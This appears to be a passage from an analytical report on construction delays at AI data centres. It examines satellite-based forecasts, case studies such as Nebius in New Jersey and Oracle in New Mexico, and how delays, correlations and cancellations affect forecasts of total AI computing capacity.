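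SynMax's estimate has weaknesses too. The company looks for cleared land and the first structures, then forecasts a range of completion dates from the history of similar projects. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) defines a delay as the gap between a site's progress and the opening date in the owner's guidance to investors or in the records of IIR Energy, a partner firm. But SynMax has not published the list of projects behind its 40 percent figure, and in its own post it describes the figure as a share of "2026 energy projects". Its forecasts have also shifted. In April it expected about 10 GW in 2026, but it later said it had consistently forecast 14 to 16 GW since January.

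The companies involved disputed the satellite evidence. A ten-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed six cleared plots and work on only one building. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Oracle, which is developing the site, said all its data centres for OpenAI were on time. SynMax and Oracle could both be right if Oracle's contract has later dates than the public ones, because owners can move a target without announcing it.

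PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* also covered the Financial Times story, in which SynMax found that construction had yet to begin on about 60 percent of projects due in 2027. This widely repeated figure is less alarming than it sounds, because in April 2026 a project due in December 2027 still had 20 months left, which is longer than a typical build.

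### What happened to the projects

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, a test of the company's own forecasts, provides the best evidence on outcomes. It covers 168 American projects, with 11 GW of capacity, that IIR Energy listed in September 2025 as due by the end of June 2026. It reports that only 5.5 GW opened on time, a poor result for dates less than ten months away. Projects added to the list after September contributed another 5.3 GW over the same period, so total new capacity cannot be forecast from delays alone.

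Satellite images were a good guide to which projects would be late. For 12 projects, the owner's date was earlier than the earliest date SynMax thought possible, and 11 of them were late. For a wider group of 100 projects, the owner's date was earlier than SynMax's median forecast, and 69 percent of their capacity was late. By subtraction, only about 0.3 GW of the remaining 3.5 GW, or roughly a tenth, was late. SynMax assessed its own forecasts, and it is not entirely clear how it divided the groups. Still, the difference between the groups is large enough to be useful to anyone who can see how far a site has progressed.

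The test also suggests that delays became more common than SynMax had expected. SynMax had earlier found that more than 8 GW of the 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026, or about 23 percent, faced delay. In the later test, half of the capacity missed its date, though the two groups are not the same.

There is no comparable test of Sightline's forecast for 2026. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an estimate from a firm called Currence, but it had the same 777 projects, 190 GW of announced capacity and range of 30 to 50 percent as Sightline's, so it should not count as independent support. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the bank Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open over the next two years. That is also a forecast, and the shortfall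 includes cancelled projects.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, is expanding into a 300 MW campus in Vineland, New Jersey. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using precast concrete and factory-made parts. Its public targets were slightly looser:

| Capacity | Target in March 2025 | Outcome |
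|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Still 50 MW in July 2026 |

The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries from suppliers added two months. Installing the electrical and cooling systems took far longer than building the shell. In September 2025 a DataOne executive said the whole building would soon be ready, but in mid-December workers were still installing the chillers for its second half.

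Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW took 10 to 11 months. That is 150 to 175 percent longer than the four-month plan, and 67 to 83 percent longer than the roughly six months between the announcement and the September target. Both overruns are large, but SemiAnalysis considers 10 to 11 months very fast for a data centre, so the plan was unusually ambitious.

Observers disagree about when the building started working. Cleanview cites a filing in which Nebius said it had delivered the first batch of computing power to its customer, Microsoft, in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. But on 9 March 2026 SynMax flew a drone with a heat-sensing camera over the site, found the rooftop cooling units uniformly cold, and concluded that the building was not operating. Few servers may have been running that day. The batches also need not have come from this building, because the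 contract lets Nebius meet a missed date with capacity from elsewhere.

The next building was also late. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Epoch AI (2026) still put the site at 50 MW, with new chillers on the ground that did not appear to be connected. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported in November that Nebius's quarterly revenue had risen 571 percent despite the delays.

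### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific provides buildings and power for CoreWeave, a cloud company, at several sites, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it told investors it would begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025. In its next quarterly results it announced a 70 MW expansion at Denton, acknowledged problems with permits, and set a new target of 250 MW across its CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025.

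Several things then went wrong at once. The chipmaker Nvidia had changed the design of its GB200 servers, so Core Scientific had to change the buildings that would hold them. The company later also blamed bad weather and construction problems, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer disrupted supplies. Their satellite image from 29 October 2025 shows several Denton buildings without chillers. They concluded that the company would miss its year-end target and warned their clients before CoreWeave reported the delay.

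It's hard to express this delay as a percentage because the original promise was to begin delivery, the later one was to reach 250 MW, and both covered several sites. The servers also changed, so the delay partly reflects a change of scope. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced operator would have allowed for most of these problems. Sightline also finds the longest delays among smaller and newer companies, so a forecaster should give real weight to the developer's record.

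SemiAnalysis presents CoreWeave as evidence of its accuracy because its forecast of 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 matches the company's own. But it published that comparison in June, before the actual figure could be known, so the match doesn't show that either forecast was correct.

### Oracle in New Mexico

Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for Stargate, the data centre programme backed by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The public schedule was for construction to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. The site was to generate its own electricity from gas, but two parts of that plan failed.

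One problem was pollution. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and needs a stricter permit. The developers divided the power supply into two plants and asked for limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and instead proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

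But fuel cells still need gas, and the site had no pipeline. The pipeline contract promised gas by 15 August 2026. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In April, staff at the federal energy regulator objected that the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. The deadline for that approval passed on 13 May, and two days later the regulator opened a full review. The developers had solved the emissions problem, but any delay to the pipeline would now delay the whole project.

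On 10 June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, at least a few months behind the original schedule. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their own estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. This delay of about two years did not change SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026, because the firm had not expected the campus to open that year. Its 1 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to individual sites.

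### Fast builds

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the usual example of speed. For its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, it converted an existing warehouse, so it did not have to wait for a shell. It projected 12 months from the start of construction to 1 GW for Colossus 2, while the slowest site in Epoch AI's data needed 3.6 years. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that xAI probably bought transformers or circuit breakers from Sieyuan, a Chinese manufacturer, instead of waiting for Western suppliers.

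SynMax reported that by June 2026 Google had agreed to rent 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 for about $920 million a month. The contract is good evidence that Google, a demanding customer, expected the site to work, but it does not show that xAI reached 1 GW within its 12 months.

Meta took another shortcut in 2025, installing servers in large fabric tents with factory-made power and cooling units while crews were still working on the permanent buildings. At one site, the fastest project in SynMax's 2025 data, crews cleared the land in late April and had the first structures up by 22 June. Yet Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the rest of the industry's, so one record build is a poor basis for forecasting a company's next site. Owners also can't always repeat these shortcuts, since a conversion requires a suitable warehouse and SynMax considers the tents riskier to operate.

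### Power, equipment and permits

Electricity is a common cause of long delays. Fortune (2025) reported that Dominion, the utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, expected connection times to grow by one to three years, with some connections taking as long as seven years in total. In Santa Clara, California, new data centres stood empty because the city's utility, which is spending $450 million on an upgrade due in 2028, could not supply them. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

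An owner can avoid that wait by generating power on site, but generating equipment can also take years to arrive. Manufacturers of the jet engines used in some generators will deliver 2025 orders between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Air permits and gas pipelines also cause delays, as in New Mexico. Only 3 percent of the projects in Sightline's 2026 count planned to rely entirely on their own power. About a quarter had not disclosed any plan for electricity, which is worrying because the buildings are due within a year.

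Transformers and switchgear usually take more than a year to arrive. The tap-changer bushing, a small part inside a large transformer, can take three to five years. The main production lines of large manufacturers such as Hitachi Energy and GE Vernova are fully booked for three to four years, and new factories take two or three years to open. Buyers can pay in advance to reserve a place in the queue, which favours rich companies that order early. A newcomer may finish its foundations before it has a delivery date for its transformer.

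Local opposition stops many projects, but probably few that were close to opening. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) cites a count showing that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most such projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 MW planned. Wang takes opposition more seriously and expects it to grow, but Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February.

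SynMax also believes that most delay comes before construction, and says that projects already under way are advancing on schedule. This seems to conflict with its own test, in which half the capacity due within ten months was late. Crews were probably working at a normal pace, but towards dates that had never allowed enough time. Half of the projects that owners had promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead. Many projects due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared theirs by the same stage, so more delays are likely.

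Shortages of electricians and pipefitters also slow the work once it begins. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies which paid high wages in Abilene are now using more factory-made units, but these do little to shorten the delay at a site whose grid connection is years away.

### What is known about costs

No public dataset compares the budgets of data centres with their final costs. Most owners are private companies that have no duty to publish either figure for individual sites, and they are nearly as secretive about dates. One exception is QTS, a developer that lists the status of its projects on its website. About a quarter of the nearly 5 GW it had announced since January 2024 was still under construction in early 2026, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

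Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 50 MW of Nebius's data centre in Vineland at $1.9 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt, which is below its typical figure of $44 billion. The lower figure could reflect good management, cheaper equipment or an error in the estimate. Without the budget that Nebius approved, nobody outside the company can tell whether the building went over budget.

There is some evidence of pressure on costs. Delfineo (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article, reports that labour costs at remote sites have risen by up to 30 percent. If labour makes up 40 percent of the $14 billion per gigawatt not spent on computing hardware, a 30 percent increase adds $1.7 billion per gigawatt, or about 4 percent of the total cost. That is a modest overrun for the whole project, but a contractor who had agreed a fixed price for the building would see its costs rise by 12 percent.

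Owners may accept such increases because delay can cost even more. SynMax estimates that large cloud companies earn about $3.5 million per quarter from each megawatt, and smaller companies that rent out AI chips earn about $5 million. A six-month delay to 100 MW would therefore postpone $700 million to $1 billion of revenue. By Epoch AI's figures, a site of that size costs about $1.4 billion excluding computing hardware, so a 58 percent overrun on that amount would add about $800 million. The postponed revenue is not all profit, and the owner may recover some of it later, but the two sums are close enough that paying extra to open sooner can make sense even if the project ends up far over budget.

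## From single sites to total computing capacity

Computing capacity limits how many AI models companies can train and run, so forecasters usually care more about the total than about any one campus. The record of late projects suggests an argument about that total:

1. Owners announce opening dates that are too early.
2. Data centres and chip fabs resemble projects that finished late.
3. Delays at different sites share causes, such as a shortage of transformers or electricians.
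4. Total computing capacity will therefore arrive later than announced.

### Objections to the argument

Many announced dates are too early, but careful forecasters don't rely on them. Knuhtsen and colleagues, for example, already give little weight to speculative projects. They consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power and approved permits. Discounting their forecast again for optimism would count the same risk twice.

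Projects that do get built are late too. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, found that large new users of electricity, including data centres, that were due to connect between 2022 and 2024 did so about 220 days late on average. The figure comes from Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, a presentation to ERCOT's board.

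Data centres may have little in common with the railways, dams and nuclear plants in the historical records. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so even a large percentage delay may amount to only a few months. The Texas figure is better evidence than any comparison with other kinds of project because it includes data centres. For chip fabs, forecasters still have to rely on such comparisons and a handful of cases.

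Some evidence points to shared causes. Connect CRE's *Gap Widens Between Data Center Announcements, Actual Construction* reports that the research firm DC Byte found projects increasingly stalling partway through development because of late grid connections, slow permits and long waits for equipment. One objection is that rich owners can avoid these problems by moving to another county or by paying for a dedicated power plant, as Meta did in a deal with the utility Entergy.

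If sites are six months late on average, total computing capacity will be about six months late even if every delay has its own cause. Shared causes mainly make the forecast less certain.

The claim that late sites make total capacity late is easier to dispute, because owners can put chips in a different building or open sites that no one had listed. In SynMax's test, projects added after the original list was made contributed almost as much capacity as the listed ones that opened on time.

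### How a delay affects a growing total

When capacity is growing quickly, a short delay causes a large shortfall. If planned capacity multiplies by g every year and all of it arrives d years late, then at any date

shortfall = 1 − g^(−d)

| Planned growth per year | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 2.5 times | 20% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 times | 24% | 42% | 67% |

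A delay of a few months could leave OpenAI well short of its planned computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast internally that it would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, capacity has to grow about 2.5-fold a year. A three-month delay would leave OpenAI with 9.5 GW at that point, and a six-month delay with 7.6 GW. The company may already have allowed for some delay in its forecast.

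A constant delay lowers capacity at every date but doesn't slow its growth. If every unopened site slipped by six months tomorrow, nothing would open for six months, and then growth would resume at its old pace. Growth stays slower only if delays keep lengthening. Suppose capacity is planned to double every 12 months, but each doubling adds another three months of delay. Capacity then doubles every 15 months, so it grows by 74 percent a year instead of 100 percent.

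The correction therefore depends on how the forecast was made. A forecaster who adds up announced projects should allow for the usual delay, but a forecast extrapolated from past growth in operating capacity already includes it, because the sites behind that growth were late too.

### Averaging over many sites

Delays at many sites partly average out, but much less if they share causes. Let s be the standard deviation of the delay at one site, n the number of equally large sites, and r the correlation between the delays at any two of them. The variance of the summed delays is n × s² for the sites themselves, plus n × (n − 1) × r × s² for the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives

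standard deviation of the average delay = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

With s at 12 months, the results are:

| Sites | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 months | 5.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 100 | 1.2 months | 4.0 months | 6.6 months |
| 1,000 | 0.4 months | 3.8 months | 6.6 months |

If delays at different sites have a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 sites to 1,000 makes almost no difference to the uncertainty in the average delay. Suppose the expected delay is six months and planned capacity doubles every year. If delays were uncorrelated, an outcome one standard deviation worse than expected would leave 100 sites about seven months late on average, with total capacity 34 percent below plan. With a correlation of 0.3, the sites would be nearly 13 months late on average, with capacity 52 percent below plan.

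The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true value would be hard to measure. In a single boom, a shortage that delays every site by six months looks the same as a habit of promising dates six months too early. Telling them apart would require records from several periods.

Real sites also differ in size, so their delays average out less than they would across equal sites. If five of 100 sites hold half the capacity, the total is about as uncertain as it would be with 19 equal sites. Even with no correlation between sites, the standard deviation rises from 1.2 months to 2.8.

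### Cancelled projects and late ones

Unlike a delayed project, a cancelled one never adds capacity. The best figures on cancellation come from *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), in which US Federal Reserve economists examined American data centre projects recorded between 2003 and 2025. Owners abandoned 33 percent of these projects at the planning stage, with the annual rate ranging from about 20 to 45 percent. They abandoned few projects once construction had begun.

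A forecaster should therefore discount each stage of development separately:

expected capacity by a date = announced capacity × chance of being built × chance of opening by that date if built

Suppose owners have announced 20 GW for the end of 2028. The probabilities in this example are assumptions:

| Stage today | Announced | Chance of being built | Chance of opening on time if built | Open by end of 2028 | Open later | Cancelled |
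|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 6 GW | 95% | 80% | 4.6 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.3 GW |
| Land, power and permits secured | 5 GW | 80% | 55% | 2.2 GW | 1.8 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Announced only | 9 GW | 30% | 15% | 0.4 GW | 2.3 GW | 6.3 GW |
| Total | 20 GW | | | 7.2 GW | 5.2 GW | 7.6 GW |

Only 7.2 GW opens on time. Of the other 12.8 GW, 5.2 GW opens late and 7.6 GW never opens, so a forecast has to count delays and cancellations separately. The table leaves out projects that nobody has announced yet. These matter little for next year, but they could supply much of the capacity that opens in five years.

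Early-stage projects can account for most of the capacity on a list. In April 2026, companies were asking to connect 445.8 GW of large loads to the Texas grid by 2033, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of that, or 72 percent, and only 5.9 GW was drawing power.

### The scarcest input

An AI data centre needs chips, a building and electricity, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another:

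operating capacity = the smallest of what the chips, the buildings and the electricity can support

If a country has chips for 12 GW, finished buildings for 10 GW and electricity for 9 GW, it can run 9 GW. Gaining or losing a gigawatt of buildings would not change that. Adding the shortfalls in chips, buildings and electricity would therefore exaggerate their effect on total capacity.

Uncertainty about supply has the opposite effect, lowering expected capacity. Suppose capacity depends on three inputs, and the supply of each is equally likely to be enough for 9 GW or 11 GW, independently of the others. Each input averages enough for 10 GW, but capacity reaches 11 GW only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. Expected capacity is therefore 9.25 GW.

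Electricity looks like the scarcest input in Texas. The consultancy Ascend Analytics forecasts that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking connection will lack matching generation in 2030 (Wilden 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

Comparing chips sold with chips in use can show whether chips are sitting idle for lack of buildings or power. Epoch AI counts computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave said its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, so its chips probably did not wait long for data centre space. If installation times rose across the industry,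 that would suggest buildings or power had become scarcer than chips.

A company with several sites can reduce the effect of a delay at one of them by sending the chips to the others. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so most capacity belongs to companies with that option. Suppose a company has ten equal sites and one is late. If each of the other nine has room for 5 percent more chips, together they can take 45 percent of the late site's chips, and the company loses 5.5 percent of its planned capacity instead of 10 percent. The company can't do this if all ten sites are waiting for transformers, because none of them can take the chips.

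Companies that use AI chips can also rent capacity from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s. This gave Anthropic more capacity without a new building, but it did not add to the world's total.

For a similar reason, cancellations can reduce total capacity less than they seem to. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that when a buyer drops out of a queue for equipment, the manufacturer gives the place to the next buyer. If transformers are the scarcest input, a cancelled project may change where capacity is built but not how much is built.

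### Forecasts that allow for delay

The Federal Reserve economists apply historical average timelines to every project on their list instead of using owners' opening dates. They assume about 11 months from plan to start and about 19 months to build a $1 billion project, with longer times for larger ones. They run 1,000 simulations, each of which randomly drops roughly a third of the planned projects. On average, American data centre investment rises from about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024 to $370 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent range of $240 billion to $450 billion. Much of the spread depends on whether a few enormous projects, such as Stargate, are dropped.

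The range is probably too narrow because it includes very little uncertainty about timing. The average wait before construction varies between simulations with a standard deviation of only half a month, while waits for individual projects had a standard deviation of 15 months. A shared shortage could lengthen all the waits at once. The averages may also be too optimistic. Brandsaas and colleagues left out recent projects that were still waiting to start, so recent projects that started quickly are overrepresented.

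ERCOT instead scales down requests for power based on past results. For its 2025 forecast, it pushed back the expected start of every large load by 180 days and cut data centres to 49.8 percent of the power they had requested, the share that earlier data centres had used. Some loads had no signed contract, only a letter from an officer of the local utility. ERCOT cut these to 55.4 percent, the share of such load due in 2024 that was running by February 2025.

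These corrections partly overlap. Some of the load missing in February 2025 was probably only late, so subtracting it and adding a 180-day delay counts some of the delay twice. ERCOT later dropped the 180-day delay for planning power lines. Its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts a 100 MW data centre with only a letter as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498, or 27.6 MW. That could still be too low for a 2030 forecast, because late projects may have opened by then.

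The right discount also depends on the consequences of being wrong. ERCOT wanted a cautious forecast of its own fee income, so it assumed a delay of 365 days and counted just 20 percent of the energy from loads backed only by a letter.

In 2026, information from utilities implied that peak demand in Texas would reach 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record of about 85 GW. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT considered correcting the forecast with a new success rate based on recent projects, but recommended using a list of projects that met stricter criteria. In July, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) reported a much lower forecast. Doubling the record would give about 170 GW, less than half the earlier figure.

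Epoch AI forecasts opening dates for individual sites. It expects 80 percent of its dates for the largest sites to be right to within three months, and 80 percent of its dates for the others to be right to within six months. It warns that future sites are more likely to be late than early, but it doesn't adjust their dates to allow for this. Its tracker covered about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, so adding up its sites does not give a world total.

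None of these methods produces a forecast of the world's AI computing capacity with a range that accounts for shared construction delays. The Federal Reserve economists forecast dollar amounts, ERCOT forecasts electricity demand in one state, and Epoch AI's site forecasts cover less than half of total capacity.

### Whether lead times are lengthening

In an article on lead times, Epoch AI argued that growth in AI companies' computing capacity would soon slow. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once, so they will expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next one. Larger steps also take longer, because a company that has bought all the chips it can get must wait for new buildings, power plants and eventually fabs:

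| Company's investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced fab | 4 to 5 years |

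Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

Most of that five-year delay comes from the assumption that investors wait to see the returns on one round of investment before making the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so a single wait at the end would be less than two years longer than today's. The delay reaches five years only because the waits add up. Epoch AI accepts that investors might find ways to judge returns sooner. Investors also seem willing to plan new sites before seeing the returns on earlier ones. By September 2025, planned American data centres were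 worth more than $1 trillion, over five times the Federal Reserve economists' estimate of annual investment at the end of that year, though owners will abandon some of those plans.

So far, the largest AI companies have not slowed down. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. This growth can't be compared directly with the 2.2-fold trend, which is in dollars, because chips became more powerful for the same money. But spending has also sped up. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that it was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

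These companies can expand their computing capacity faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the total. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their capacity could hardly grow faster than the world's.

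The world's total is therefore a better test of whether construction is slowing growth. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The figures count chips when they are sold, so they would not show a delay in switching them on.

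Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that total computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and in October that new capacity was doubling every nine months. These figures don't show a slowdown, because the January figure covers all the chips in the world and the October figure covers only the chips sold each quarter. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will fall towards the same rate even if no project takes longer.

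A one-year delay for each tenfold increase in capacity would noticeably slow growth. At 2.5 times a year, capacity grows tenfold in 2.5 years. Taking 3.5 years instead would cut growth to 1.9 times a year, even if the delays did not accumulate. But Epoch AI also considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months. Growth would then be 2.2 times a year, which is hard to tell apart from 2.5 with only a few years of uneven sales.

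Lead times at individual sites may be shorter than the article assumed. Its example of a long project was Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, expected in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, more than three times the capacity it projected for Colossus 2 in July 2026. The 2028 date may refer to a different phase of the campus than the article's date, and it is still a forecast.
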